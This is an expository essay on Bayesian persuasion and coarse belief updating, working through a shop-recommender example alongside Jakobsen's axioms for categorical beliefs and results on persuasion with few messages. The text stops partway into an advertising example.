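# Persuading and advising people who hold beliefs in a few categories

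## How an informed adviser can influence a rational listener

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory about influence through information alone. A sender knows something that matters to a receiver, who has a decision to make. The sender cannot pay or threaten the receiver or change their options, and can only choose what the receiver gets to learn. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the field its name and its standard model. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) lists later applications to school grades, bank stress tests, police patrols, medical research and route-planning software. The standard model assumes a receiver who handles probabilities exactly. People who sort their beliefs into a few categories, such as "low", "medium" and "high", do not fit that assumption, but the standard model is the benchmark for analyzing their case.

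### A shop, a buyer and a recommendation

An online shop's recommender system can tell whether a product is good or bad for a particular buyer, but the buyer cannot. Whether the product is good or bad is the *state*. Before seeing any recommendation, the buyer puts the probability of "good" at 0.3. This is the *prior*, and the shop shares it because 30% of its products are good. A good product is worth 1 to the buyer, a bad one is worth −1, and not buying is worth 0. Buying is therefore at least as good on average as not buying only if the probability of "good" is at least 0.5. This probability is the buyer's *action threshold*, and the model assumes that a buyer exactly at the threshold buys. The shop earns the same from every sale.

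Kamenica and Gentzkow used these numbers in an example where a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant whose prior chance of guilt is 30%. Lin and Liu (2022) applied them to used-car sales in *Credible Persuasion*.

The shop can influence the buyer only through a *signalling scheme*, a rule that sets how often the buyer sees each *message* in each state. The shop must fix the scheme, and the buyer must learn what it is, before chance determines whether the product is good. The scheme then produces a message. The buyer reads it, uses Bayes' rule to work out the new probability that the product is good (the *Bayesian posterior*), and decides whether to buy.

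Suppose the shop recommends every good product and a share q of the bad ones. Out of 100 products, it recommends 30 good ones and 70q bad ones, so the posterior probability that a recommended product is good is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

| Share of bad products recommended | Belief after a recommendation | Chance of a sale | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1/7 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
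| 3/7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 3/7 the shop recommends 60 products in 100, half of them bad, and sells all 60. The buyer knows that 70% of the stock is bad, how the scheme works and why the shop chose it, but still has no better option than to follow the recommendations. If the shop recommended one more bad product, the buyer's belief that a recommended product is good would fall below 0.5, and sales would stop. The shop can recommend this many bad products because it loses no sales by withholding a recommendation from the rest, since the buyer would not have bought them without advice either.

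The last column shows that under the shop's best scheme, the buyer does exactly as well as with no recommender, so the shop keeps the whole value of its information. The shop cannot push the buyer's payoff below zero, because a rational buyer could always ignore the message.

### Why 0.6 is the ceiling

A more elaborate scheme with more messages could not sell more, because the posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the prior. Economists call this constraint *Bayes plausibility*. It holds because the probability of a message times the posterior after it is the probability that the message appears and the product is good. Adding this up over all messages gives the prior probability that the product is good. In the example, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

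Now let P be the total probability of messages that lead to a purchase. Each of them leaves a posterior of at least 0.5, so together they contribute at least 0.5P to the average, and the remaining messages cannot contribute less than zero. Hence 0.5P ≤ 0.3, and P is at most 0.6. For any prior p below the action threshold t, the same argument gives

highest chance of a sale = p / t.

If the buyer's prior already reaches the threshold, the buyer will buy without persuasion, and the shop does best to say nothing. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, explain the formula in terms of waste. A posterior above the threshold wastes good products on making the buyer more confident than necessary, and a posterior between zero and the threshold wastes them on buyers who will not buy.

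The shop can recommend a share p(1 − t) / ((1 − p)t) of bad products. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, use a value v for a good product and a price c, so the threshold is c/v and the share is p/(1 − p) × (v/c − 1), capped at 1. With v twice c and p = 0.3, the share is again 3/7. More cautious buyers get more honest advice. At a threshold of 0.9, the shop can recommend only about one bad product in 21, and its chance of a sale falls to a third, barely above the 0.3 it would have if it were fully honest.

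Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved the converse, that Bayes plausibility is the only constraint. For any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some scheme produces it. To produce a posterior b with overall probability w from a prior p, the sender gives the message with probability bw/p in the good state and (1 − b)w/(1 − p) in the bad state. With p = 0.3, b = 0.5 and w = 0.6, these probabilities are 1 and 3/7. The converse makes the theory usable, because a sender can first choose which beliefs to create and then work out the messages.

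### Reading the best scheme off a graph

The sender's problem can then be shown on a graph, with the buyer's belief on the horizontal axis and the shop's payoff (1 for a sale, 0 otherwise) on the vertical axis. The payoff curve is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. A scheme that produces two posteriors corresponds to a straight line between two points on the curve, and the line's height at the prior, 0.3, is the shop's average payoff. Under full disclosure, the line joins the points at beliefs 0 and 1, so the average payoff is 0.3. A line joining the points at beliefs 0 and 0.5 gives an average payoff of 0.6.

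Repeating the exercise for every prior gives the *concavification* of the payoff curve, the smallest concave function lying on or above it, like a string pulled tight over the top of the curve. In this example, it equals twice the belief up to 0.5 and stays at 1 afterwards. Its height at the prior is the highest expected payoff the sender can achieve, and its distance above the payoff curve at that point is the gain from persuasion. If the payoff curve is concave throughout, the two coincide and the sender can do no better than staying silent. If the curve is convex throughout, the concavification is a straight line between its endpoints, and full disclosure is optimal. The shop's payoff is a step function, which is neither concave nor convex, so its best scheme is partly informative.

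The method predates the field. Kamenica recounts that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed it in the 1960s while studying for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency what American negotiating behaviour might reveal to the Soviet side. The method works as a drawing only when there are two or three possible states of the world. With more states, it gives general properties of the best scheme but not the scheme itself.

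### One message per action

Shops often use more grades than "recommended" and "not recommended", but the extra grades gain them nothing with a rational buyer. Suppose an "excellent" label leaves the buyer with a 0.8 probability that the product is good, a "good" label leaves them with 0.5, and they buy in both cases. If the shop merges the two labels, the new posterior is a weighted average of the old ones, so it lies between 0.5 and 0.8 and the buyer still buys. Replacing several messages with one is called *pooling*. Here it even helps the shop, because the merged posterior is above the buyer's threshold and the shop can therefore give the label to a few more bad products without losing the sale.

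The argument holds for any number of actions. Expected payoffs are linear in belief, so an action that is best at two beliefs is also best at every belief in between, and merging all the messages that lead to the same action doesn't change what the receiver does. Kamenica and Gentzkow concluded that a sender need only consider schemes whose messages are recommended actions, which the receiver then follows. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, stated that a sender never needs more than n messages when there are n actions. Having fewer messages can lower the sender's payoff. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication*, showed that a sender with n products that look alike in advance, but only k messages, may get no more than roughly k/n of the best payoff.

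The merging argument works only if the sender knows the receiver's threshold. Gao and Ma (2026), in *Recommendations with Costly Verification*, studied buyers who can check a product themselves, some easily and some with great difficulty. A platform facing such a mix of buyers can do strictly better with several grades of recommendation than with one.

### What commitment means for a deployed recommender

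So far the example has assumed that the shop keeps to its scheme, but the shop has a reason not to. Once the buyer trusts its recommendations, recommending another bad product brings another sale, so a shop that decides case by case would recommend everything. The buyer foresees this and stops listening. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2024) uses the prosecutor's numbers and reports success rates of 0 without commitment, 0.3 for a sender who can commit but cannot randomise, and 0.6 for a sender who can do both.

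The same graph shows what a sender loses without commitment. If a sender cares only about the listener's action and cannot commit, every message it uses must give it the same payoff, because otherwise it would send only the better one. It can therefore join only points of equal height on the payoff curve, as Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) showed in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*. At a prior of 0.3, no horizontal line joining such points gives the shop a payoff above zero, so commitment raises the shop's payoff by the full 0.6.

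For a real recommender, commitment would mean a software rule that applies to the whole catalogue and stays in place long enough for users to learn how far to trust it. Buyers don't have to read the code if they know that about half of what the shop recommends turns out well. Dughmi and Xu mention that commitment can arise naturally from repeated dealings, because a sender with a long horizon has credibility to lose. *No-Regret Bayesian Recommendation to Homogeneous Users* (2022) makes a similar argument for platforms that cannot change their scheme daily and whose users may return several times before it changes.

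Lin and Liu studied buyers who see only how often a seller gives each message, say 60% "pass" and 40% "fail". This is sometimes enough to make the messages credible. A seller who earns the same on every sale has no reason to cheat within those totals, because passing a bad product in place of a good one earns nothing extra. But the car dealer in their example would rather keep the good cars. This dealer can fail every good car, pass 6/7 of the bad ones and still show 60% passes. Buyers who understand this incentive buy nothing. By the same logic, a public recommendation rate would not reassure the customers of a shop that earns more on its worse products.

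Actual platforms probably sit somewhere in the middle. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, use transparent commitment as a benchmark and model a platform that binds itself only in some cases, without users seeing when it does. In their model, a trusted certifier publishes past recommendations and their outcomes, and this record can give users enough reason to follow the advice even if they never learn the policy behind it.

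Buyers may want the shop to be able to commit to how it recommends products. In the simple example they end up with zero either way, but in Gao and Ma's model, where buyers can check for themselves, commitment benefits both sides. A platform that can't commit keeps recommending more bad products until a false recommendation earns no more than honestly suggesting the safe alternative. One that can commit stops earlier because it takes into account the trust it would lose.

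### What the sender wants

The same analysis applies to a sender who wants to help the receiver. If the shop cared only about the buyer's gain, its payoff curve would be 0 up to a belief of 0.5 and then rise in a straight line to 1. That curve is convex, so full disclosure is best, and the shop needs no commitment because it has nothing to gain by misleading the buyer. Kamenica and Lin note that this holds whenever sender and receiver have identical payoffs. Conflict arises when the sender has any aim other than helping the receiver decide well by the receiver's own standards.

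An adviser whose aims differ from the listener's need not be selfish. Dughmi and Xu describe a financial adviser who cares about long-term returns and an investor who looks only at the short term. Each of two stocks is equally likely to bring low, moderate or high short-term returns, and only stocks with moderate short-term returns do well in the long run. If the adviser reveals everything, the investor picks the stock with the higher short-term return, which is a moderate one a third of the time. If the adviser recommends the moderate stock whenever there is exactly one, and otherwise picks at random, the investor has reason to follow the recommendation and gets a moderate stock five-ninths of the time. Whether this is good advice or manipulation depends on whose view of the investor's interests one accepts.

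### The rational receiver

All of these results assume that the receiver knows the scheme, applies Bayes' rule to each message without error, and acts on the exact result. Galat and Rizoiu tested the resulting predictions in a preregistered experiment with 7,391 repeated sales games, played against a shared pool of software agents and people. Their sellers randomised how many bad products to recommend. Where the prior was high enough for a rational buyer to keep buying even if every product was recommended, recommending everything raised sales from 61% to 81% of the maximum, about half the predicted rise. Where a rational buyer would have stopped buying altogether, sales fell by only about 7 points. Sales therefore moved in the predicted direction, but by much less than predicted. The sellers had made no binding promise and the pool mixed software agents with people, so the result is a poor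 measure of how people update their beliefs.

Pan and colleagues model one such weakness, in which a receiver moves only part of the way from the prior to the Bayesian posterior, as people may do when they distrust an algorithm. If the shop's buyer moves half the way, their belief reaches 0.5 only when the Bayesian posterior reaches 0.7, and the best chance of a sale drops from 0.6 to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. This buyer reacts too little to the evidence but still reacts to every change in it. A buyer who keeps only a category in mind may treat posteriors of 0.45 and 0.55 as the same belief, so a shop that aims for exactly 0.5 can no longer count on the sale.

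## What it means to hold beliefs in categories

A buyer who remembers only that a product has a "medium" chance of being good still needs some probability to act on. *Coarse Bayesian Updating* (Jakobsen, 2025) models such a person. Every possible belief belongs to exactly one category, and each category contains one *representative belief*. When a message arrives, the person finds the category that contains the Bayesian posterior and acts on that category's representative belief. Someone who revises beliefs this way is a *coarse receiver*.

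The definition also requires every category to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two beliefs in a category also belongs to that category. Finally, the prior must be one of the representative beliefs, so that a person who learns nothing keeps their original belief. The categories need not be sensible or equal in size, and two people with the same prior can have different categories. Jakobsen treats categories as personal characteristics, much as economists usually treat priors.

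### The shop's buyer with three categories

When there are two states, such as "good" and "bad", a belief is a number between 0 and 1, and a convex category is an interval or a single point. Suppose the shop's buyer, whose prior is 0.3, thinks in terms of "low", "medium" and "high".

| Category | Bayesian posterior | Representative belief | Likelihood ratio of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | below 1/3 | 0.3 (the prior) | below 7/6 |
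| Medium | 1/3 to below 2/3 | 0.5 | 7/6 to below 14/3 |
| High | 2/3 and above | 5/6 | 14/3 and above |

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the message appears for a good product as for a bad one. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 3 to 7 gives the posterior odds. The two *category borders*, probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, correspond to odds of 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, so the posterior odds reach them at likelihood ratios of 7/6 and 14/3.

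If the shop recommends every good product and one bad product in seven, the posterior probability that a recommended product is good is 0.75, but the buyer acts as if it were 5/6. The buyer treats posteriors of 0.45 and 0.62 both as 0.5. A message that proves the product is bad leaves the buyer's belief at 0.3, because this buyer can't hold a lower one.

Unlike Bayesian posteriors, the beliefs the buyer acts on need not average to the prior. If the shop reveals everything, the buyer acts on a belief of 5/6 for the 30% of products that are good and 0.3 for the rest. These beliefs average 0.46, while the prior is 0.3.

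Categories can also differ in size. If every category is a single point, the person is an ordinary Bayesian. Someone with one wide category around the prior and single points everywhere else ignores weak evidence but responds to strong evidence as a Bayesian would. Someone with wide categories only near 0 and 1 is Bayesian except when the evidence justifies near-certainty. With three states, the possible beliefs form a triangle, and the categories are convex pieces of it.

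### Three axioms

Nobody can see another person's categories directly. Jakobsen therefore asks which patterns of belief revision would show that someone has them.

Two numbers are enough to describe a message to the buyer: the probability that it appears when the product is good and the probability that it appears when the product is bad. For example, the message s = (0.6, 0.2) appears for 60% of good products and 20% of bad ones. Let B(s) be the Bayesian posterior after s, and μ(s) the belief the buyer actually adopts. The message e = (1, 1) always appears, so it gives the buyer no information and μ(e) is the prior. The prior assigns positive probability to every state.

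The axiom of *Homogeneity* is:

if s = λt for some number λ > 0, then μ(s) = μ(t).

A person's reaction to a message depends only on its likelihood ratio, not on how common the message is. The messages (0.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.1) both have a ratio of 3 and lead to a posterior of about 0.56, so the person must react to them in the same way.

*Cognizance* concerns pooling:

if μ(s) = μ(t), then μ(s + t) = μ(s).

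The sum s + t is the pooled message. For example, the messages (0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2) have posteriors of about 0.56 and 0.46, and the buyer regards both as medium. The pooled message is (0.7, 0.3), and its posterior is exactly 0.5, also medium. The name refers to self-knowledge, because people who know that either message would lead them to the same belief should adopt that belief when they learn only that one of the two has appeared.

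*Confirmation* is:

if B(t) = μ(s) for some message s, then μ(t) = μ(s).

When the evidence gives a posterior exactly equal to a belief the person can hold, the person adopts that belief. Jakobsen writes the condition equivalently as t being proportional to μ(s)/μ(e), dividing state by state. The message (0.7, 0.06) gives a posterior of exactly 5/6, so the buyer must move to 5/6.

An earlier model of categories violates Confirmation. In Mullainathan's (2003) *Thinking Through Categories*, people switch categories only when they have seen enough data to suggest that another one fits better. They compare categories by a score, which is how well a category fits the data multiplied by how common the category is to begin with. An earlier version of *Coarse Bayesian Updating* (Jakobsen, 2021) gives an example with a prior of 1/3 and two candidate beliefs, 1/4 and 1/5. When the evidence points exactly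 to 1/4, that belief scores 0.301 and 1/5 scores 0.315, so the person adopts 1/5 even though the evidence supports 1/4.

### Why the axioms produce categories

Jakobsen's Theorem 1 states that a person satisfies the three axioms if and only if some set of convex categories, each containing its representative belief, generates all of their revisions. It also states that this set is unique, so an experimenter who observed the person's reaction to every possible message could work out the exact categories.

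The proof starts from a person's complete record of reactions. With the prior fixed, two messages lead to the same Bayesian posterior exactly when they have the same likelihood ratio. Homogeneity then implies that the person's belief depends only on the Bayesian posterior. Each category is the set of all posteriors that lead to the same belief.

The next step is to show that these groups are convex. As with the shop's merged labels, the pooled posterior is a weighted average of the original two:

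B(αs + βt) = w B(s) + (1 − w) B(t).

Here α and β scale how often each message appears, and w is the share of the pooled message that comes from s. We can get any posterior between B(s) and B(t) by choosing α and β. If s and t lead to the same belief, scaling them does not change that belief (Homogeneity), and neither does pooling them (Cognizance), so every posterior in between belongs to the same group. Under Confirmation, evidence that points exactly to an adopted belief must lead to that belief, so the adopted belief lies inside its own group.

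Without Cognizance, a person could have a category called "clear-cut" that covers beliefs below 0.1 and above 0.9. Pooling a message that leads to a belief below 0.1 with one that leads to a belief above 0.9 could then leave a posterior of 0.5, which is outside the category.

### One step away from Bayes' rule

An ordinary Bayesian satisfies the three axioms and their converses. Jakobsen's Proposition 1 shows that, under mild conditions, a coarse receiver who also satisfies the converse of any one axiom is a Bayesian.

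The converse of Homogeneity is that two messages lead to the same belief only if they have the same likelihood ratio. If this held, each category would contain only one posterior, because all posteriors in a category lead to the same belief. The converse of Confirmation is that μ(t) = μ(s) only if B(t) = μ(s). Setting t = s gives B(s) = μ(s), which is Bayes' rule.

The converse of Cognizance is that μ(s + t) = μ(s) only if μ(s) = μ(t). Suppose one message gives the buyer a posterior of 0.5, and the shop pools it with a very rare message whose posterior is 0.9. The pooled posterior might be 0.51, which is still "medium". The buyer then reacts to the pooled message just as he would to the common one, although the rare message alone would have led to "high". This can happen whenever a category includes the beliefs immediately around its representative belief, so the converse rules out such categories.

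This last argument needs two conditions. First, the person must change their belief after at least some messages, since someone who never does would satisfy the converse trivially. Second, every category larger than a point must be *regular*, meaning that it has the full dimension of the space of beliefs and its representative belief lies in its interior. The buyer's three categories are regular.

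An example with three states shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose a product can be good, mediocre or faulty, and a buyer tracks the chance of "good" exactly but always splits the remainder between "mediocre" and "faulty" in their prior proportions. This buyer's categories are lines across the triangle of beliefs. Pooling messages from two different lines gives a posterior on a third line, so the converse of Cognizance holds even though the buyer is not Bayesian. Jakobsen notes that the converses of Homogeneity and Confirmation need no regularity condition.

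Under the proposition's conditions, a coarse receiver who isn't fully Bayesian must violate all three converses, and so must make three kinds of error:

- *Treating different evidence as the same.* The buyer reacts identically to posteriors of 0.35 and 0.65.
- *Losing a distinction when messages are pooled.* Suppose two equally common labels have posteriors of 0.6 and 0.3. Seen separately, they lead the buyer to "medium" and "low". If the shop replaces them with one label, the posterior is 0.45 and the buyer acts on 0.5, just as if the better label had appeared.
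- *Extrapolating.* Evidence that supports a belief of only 0.7 takes the buyer to 5/6.

Jakobsen shows that these errors account for all the non-Bayesian behaviour in the model.

### Reacting too little and too much

People under-react when their beliefs move less from the prior than the evidence warrants, and over-react when their beliefs move more. The three-category buyer does both. Evidence that moves the posterior only from 0.3 to 0.32 has no effect on the buyer. The buyer's belief moves to 0.5 whether the posterior is 0.4 or 0.6, so they over-react in the first case and under-react in the second. In the high category, the buyer over-reacts when the posterior is 0.7 and under-reacts when it is 0.95.

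Whether the buyer over-reacts or under-reacts depends on where the representative belief lies within its category. With the same borders, but with 1/3 representing "medium" and 2/3 representing "high", the buyer would never over-react, because each representative belief would be at the end of its category nearest the prior. Ruling out under-reaction is harder, because each representative belief must be at the end farthest from the prior, and the prior's category must be a single point. Any wider category around the prior would make the buyer ignore some evidence.

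If every representative belief is at the top of its category, the person raises their belief easily but lowers it reluctantly. Jakobsen relates this to experiments in which people under-reacted to bad news about their own attractiveness but responded to good news roughly in line with Bayes' rule.

All of these one-sided patterns depend on representative beliefs lying exactly on category borders. If those beliefs move inwards even slightly, the receiver over-reacts to some messages and under-reacts to others. Jakobsen therefore expects most coarse receivers to make both errors, with similar messages usually producing the same one.

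This flexibility helps the model fit a mixed body of evidence. Jakobsen cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Daniel Benjamin that found under-reaction was the most common bias, and studies that found over-reaction in financial markets. The title of a paper by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, describes a more specific pattern. A coarse receiver would show this pattern if the prior's category were a single point with one wide category on each side. The three-category buyer would not, because they ignore the weakest evidence.

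Another recent result is harder to reconcile with the model. *The Inference‐Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants under-reacted to signals when judging the underlying state but over-reacted to the same signals when forecasting future outcomes. A coarse receiver has one belief after each message, so if that belief moved too little, a forecast calculated from it would also move too little. The model could fit this result only if people used different categories for the two questions.

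### Four explanations of the same behaviour

The axioms describe behaviour, and Jakobsen offers four accounts of the thinking behind it.

People may be choosing between *competing theories*. The representative beliefs are then the theories they take seriously, and the borders are their standards of proof for switching. On this account, one person can persuade another without new facts, as when jurors who have heard the same evidence argue about where "reasonable doubt" begins. Jakobsen's 2021 version adds that people who consider only a few theories can fall for false dilemmas, because they overlook plausible alternatives.

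*Limited computation* is a simpler explanation. The person wants to find the exact posterior but cannot, so they use one belief to approximate every posterior in a range. People may differ in what they consider a good enough approximation.

In *categorical thinking*, the categories come first, and each category's representative belief is a typical member. For instance, some investors choose between styles of shares instead of individual shares, so they treat each share as average for its style. This resembles Kahneman and Tversky's representativeness heuristic, in which people judge probability by resemblance. But people who use that heuristic ignore the prior, whereas a coarse receiver's category depends on the Bayesian posterior and therefore on the prior.

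The *distorted signals* account places the error earlier, in how the person perceives the message. Jakobsen's Theorem 2 shows that any coarse receiver can be described as someone who mishears the message and then applies Bayes' rule perfectly. In symbols, μ(s) = B(d(s)), where d turns the actual message into the perceived one. The three-category buyer perceives only three strengths of evidence, with likelihood ratios of 1, 7/3 and 35/3. A message with a ratio of 3 sounds to them like one with a ratio of 7/3, which moves their belief to exactly 0.5.

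The distortion d must satisfy counterparts of the three axioms. If two messages have the same likelihood ratio, their distorted versions must have the same ratio as each other. If the distorted versions of two messages have the same ratio, the distorted version of any mixture of the two messages must also have that ratio. Applying the distortion a second time must change nothing.

The four accounts predict the same beliefs after a single message, but distorted perception and coarse beliefs can lead to different results over a series of messages. Jakobsen suggests that experimenters could also ask people about their reasoning. Asking what would change their minds probes their standard of proof, and asking for a range of plausible probabilities may reveal limited computation.

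### Does the buyer have to calculate the posterior first?

The buyer may be able to find the right category without calculating the exact Bayesian posterior. An early draft, *Coarse Bayesianism* (Jakobsen, 2019), describes an agent who computes the posterior and then replaces it with a representative belief. This seems to defeat the purpose of the definition, because someone who can compute the posterior has no need of categories. The draft also offers a second interpretation, in which the agent works out only the region where the posterior lies.

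The 2025 version relies on the second idea. People can go through the evidence in small steps and rule out possibilities until only one category remains. A buyer who remembers that roughly half of past recommendations turned out well can already choose "medium". This idea works well when the posterior lies well inside a category, but less well near a border, because deciding whether a posterior of 0.66 is above or below 2/3 takes almost as much precision as calculating it.

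A similar puzzle arises for people who ignore weak evidence, since they seem to need to assess the evidence before they can know it is weak. Jakobsen answers that the distorted-signals account, in which people fail to notice the message, describes them best.

The answer also depends on what the sender displays. If an AI system tells a user that a product is 62% likely to be good, the user doesn't have to calculate the probability. A user who still acts on "medium" must have another reason, such as a habit of thinking in categories or a standard of proof that 62% doesn't meet.

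### Framing, rare messages and trust

Homogeneity rules out some framing effects. A coarse receiver draws the same conclusion from the same likelihoods whether the sender expresses them as percentages or as frequencies. If rewording alone changes someone's belief, the model does not describe that person.

The axiom also implies that the rarity of a message is irrelevant. Noor and Yang (2026) question this in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, arguing that Homogeneity amounts to complete trust in the source. In their example, a family member sends a text asking for money with probability 2/3 when in need and 1/3 otherwise. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. The likelihood ratio is 2 in both cases, but the acquaintance's text looks much more like a scam.

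Suppose the recipient thinks there is a 1% chance that a scammer is at work who would send the text regardless of need. The ratio then falls from 2 to 1.97 for the family member's text but to 1.01 for the acquaintance's, which makes the acquaintance's text almost worthless as evidence of need. Noor and Yang prove that a person who violates Homogeneity but keeps the other properties of Bayesian updating behaves like a Bayesian who has such doubts about the source.

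There is some evidence that people do react to how rare a signal is. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Saeed (2026) in which participants updated less on average when a signal was rarer but had the same likelihood ratio. This counts against Homogeneity, but not against categories in particular, because the other non-Bayesian rules that Noor and Yang compare also satisfy the axiom. A recommender's users may therefore disregard an unusual label because they suspect an error, however favourable the odds it implies.

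### Beliefs that do not add up

In Tversky and Kahneman's "Linda" problem, many people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. No probability distribution can represent this mistake, known as the conjunction fallacy, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A coarse receiver's representative beliefs may be wrong, but they are always probability distributions, so the model cannot account for the fallacy.

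The same requirement restricts how the buyer uses the categories. A buyer at the prior gives "good" a probability of 0.3 and "bad" a probability of 0.7. If they sorted the two probabilities separately, "good" would be low and "bad" would be high. The representative values would then be 0.3 and 5/6, which add up to more than 1. The model avoids this by sorting whole distributions, so a buyer in the low category always gives "bad" a probability of 0.7. People who judge each possibility separately could easily violate the requirement.

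### Stakes and sudden jumps

A coarse receiver's beliefs also do not depend on the stakes. The buyer would use the same three categories for a kettle and for a medical treatment. Jakobsen lists this as a limitation in the 2021 version, though ordinary Bayesian beliefs do not depend on the stakes either. The limitation matters more for a coarse receiver, because someone facing a serious decision might well think in finer categories.

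The model's most distinctive prediction is that beliefs jump at category borders. If the shop recommends every good product and slightly less than 3/14 of the bad ones, the posterior is just above 2/3 and the buyer acts on a belief of 5/6. If the share rises slightly above 3/14, the buyer's belief drops to 0.5. Changes in the share that don't cross a border have no effect on the buyer's belief. Jakobsen accepts that the model can only approximate beliefs that change smoothly.

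Testing whether people's beliefs jump between categories requires showing each person many similar messages and analyzing each person's responses separately. Someone who gives a non-Bayesian response to one message should usually give exactly the same response to slightly stronger and slightly weaker ones. Group averages could hide this pattern, because individual jumps can blend into a smooth curve when people have different borders between categories.

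## Coarse beliefs, coarse messages and coarse views of the world

Someone's beliefs can jump even if they don't think in categories. If a shop rates its products with one, two or three stars, a rational buyer will end up with one of only three beliefs about a product, because the shop can send only three messages. Beliefs can also go wrong because the buyer lumps together situations, or possible states of the world, that the sender can tell apart. Economists call all three limits "coarse", but each gives the sender a different opportunity.

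### A star rating and an exact score

Suppose the shop's recommender scores each of 100 products by the exact probability that the product is good for the buyer. The average score is 0.3, the same as the prior in the earlier examples. One buyer is rational but sees only stars. The other sees the exact score but sorts it into the three categories described earlier, with borders at 1/3 and 2/3.

| Score | Products | Stars | Belief of the rational buyer, who sees stars | Belief of the coarse buyer, who sees scores |
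|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | one | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 15 | two | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 15 | two | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | three | 0.9 | 5/6 |

With the payoffs and the action threshold of 0.5 from the earlier examples, both buy the 40 products with two or three stars, and each gains 8 in total. Nobody could tell from their purchases which of them has the categories.

The two buyers respond differently when the shop changes what it shows. If the rational buyer sees exact scores, they stop buying the 15 products that score 0.4, and their gain rises from 8 to 11. The coarse buyer has had the exact scores all along and still gains only 8. If the shop instead keeps its stars but gives two stars to each of five products that score 0.1, the average score of two-star products drops to 0.44, and the rational buyer, who knows the scheme, stops buying any of them. The coarse buyer, who reads the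 scores, buys the same products as before, because changing how the shop assigns stars does not change the buyer's own categories.

Neither limit depends on how well the shop predicts. In *Coordination on a Grid*, Hou (2026) makes the same distinction for people who try to coordinate using published reports, separating a report's resolution from the accuracy of the measurement behind it.

### Persuading with k messages

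A limit on the number of messages matters only if it is lower than both the number of states and the number of actions. Aybas and Turkel (2021), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, study a sender who faces such a limit and a receiver who is fully rational. In their June 2026 revision, they work out how much an extra message is worth.

Suppose a shop knows which of four laptops, A to D, suits a buyer. Each is equally likely to be the right one. The buyer will buy a laptop only if they are at least 75% sure it is right, and the shop earns the same from any sale.

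With three messages, the shop can recommend A, B or C whenever that laptop is right, and choose among the three at random when D is right. Each recommendation is then correct 75% of the time, so the buyer always buys. With two messages, the shop cannot make both persuasive. If it recommended A with one and B with the other, each with 75% accuracy, A or B would have to be right 75% of the time, but that happens only half the time. The shop does best by recommending A with 75% accuracy and making no sale with the other message. It then sells a laptop one time in three.

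Ordinary concavification lets the sender average as many points on the payoff graph as needed, but a sender with k messages can average at most k. Aybas and Turkel define the *k-concavification* as the highest payoff this limit allows at each prior.

They also show how to find it with the standard method. Any k posteriors that average to the prior lie in a flat slice of at most k − 1 dimensions that passes through the prior. With three states and two messages, the slice is a line through the prior across the triangle of beliefs. The sender can concavify the payoff curve along each such line and choose the line that gives the highest value at the prior. Within a slice, the limit on messages no longer matters, because k points are always enough for concavification in k − 1 dimensions. The two ends of the line act as artificial states, each a mixture of real ones, so choosing a line means choosing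 what the messages will be about.

Write V(k) for the sender's best payoff with k messages, on a scale where the worst possible payoff is zero. For any k of at least 2, Aybas and Turkel prove that

V(k + 1) − V(k) ≤ 2/(k − 1) × V(k).

The proof starts from the best scheme with k + 1 messages and arranges the messages in a circle. Merging two neighbours leaves a scheme with k messages, whose payoff is at most V(k). There are k + 1 ways to do this, and each message is left unmerged in k − 1 of them. Merged messages contribute at least zero, so the average payoff of the resulting schemes is at least (k − 1)/(k + 1) times V(k + 1). V(k) must be at least as large as this average, and rearranging gives the bound.

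The bound allows larger gains from an extra message when messages are few. A third message can at most triple the sender's payoff, and it does so in the laptop example, so no tighter bound can hold in general. A twelfth message can raise the payoff by at most a fifth. Applying the bound repeatedly shows that two messages always give the sender at least a tenth of the payoff that five would.

An extra message can add more than the one before it. In the laptop example, the second message adds 1/3 to the chance of a sale, the third adds 2/3 and the fourth adds nothing. As long as one message must lead to no sale, each extra message lets the shop recommend one more product, starting with the most likely. The last useful message adds more because it removes the "no sale" message. The value of an extra message also depends on how hard the buyer is to convince. If the buyer's threshold were 0.5,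 two messages would be enough and a third would add nothing. At a threshold of 0.8, the third message would add about 0.31.

Credit ratings provide some evidence of how senders use a small vocabulary. Aybas and Turkel cite a 2012 study by Griffin and Tang of 916 collateralized debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of debt. On average, 75.5% of each deal was rated AAA, the top rating, although the rating agency's own model supported only 63.4%. A sender would do this to put as much in the best category as investors will tolerate. But an agency might also do this if investors misunderstood its ratings, and Aybas and Turkel's model assumes that investors understand them.

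### When the receiver prefers fewer messages

Having more messages never hurts the sender, but it can hurt the receiver. In the January 2024 version of their paper, Aybas and Turkel give the example of an advertiser who knows how well a product matches each customer. There is no match for 65% of customers, a weak match for 10% and a strong match for 25%. Customers click on an ad if they are at least two-thirds sure of a weak match, and buy if they are at least two-thirds sure of a strong one. The advertiser values clicks and purchases equally.

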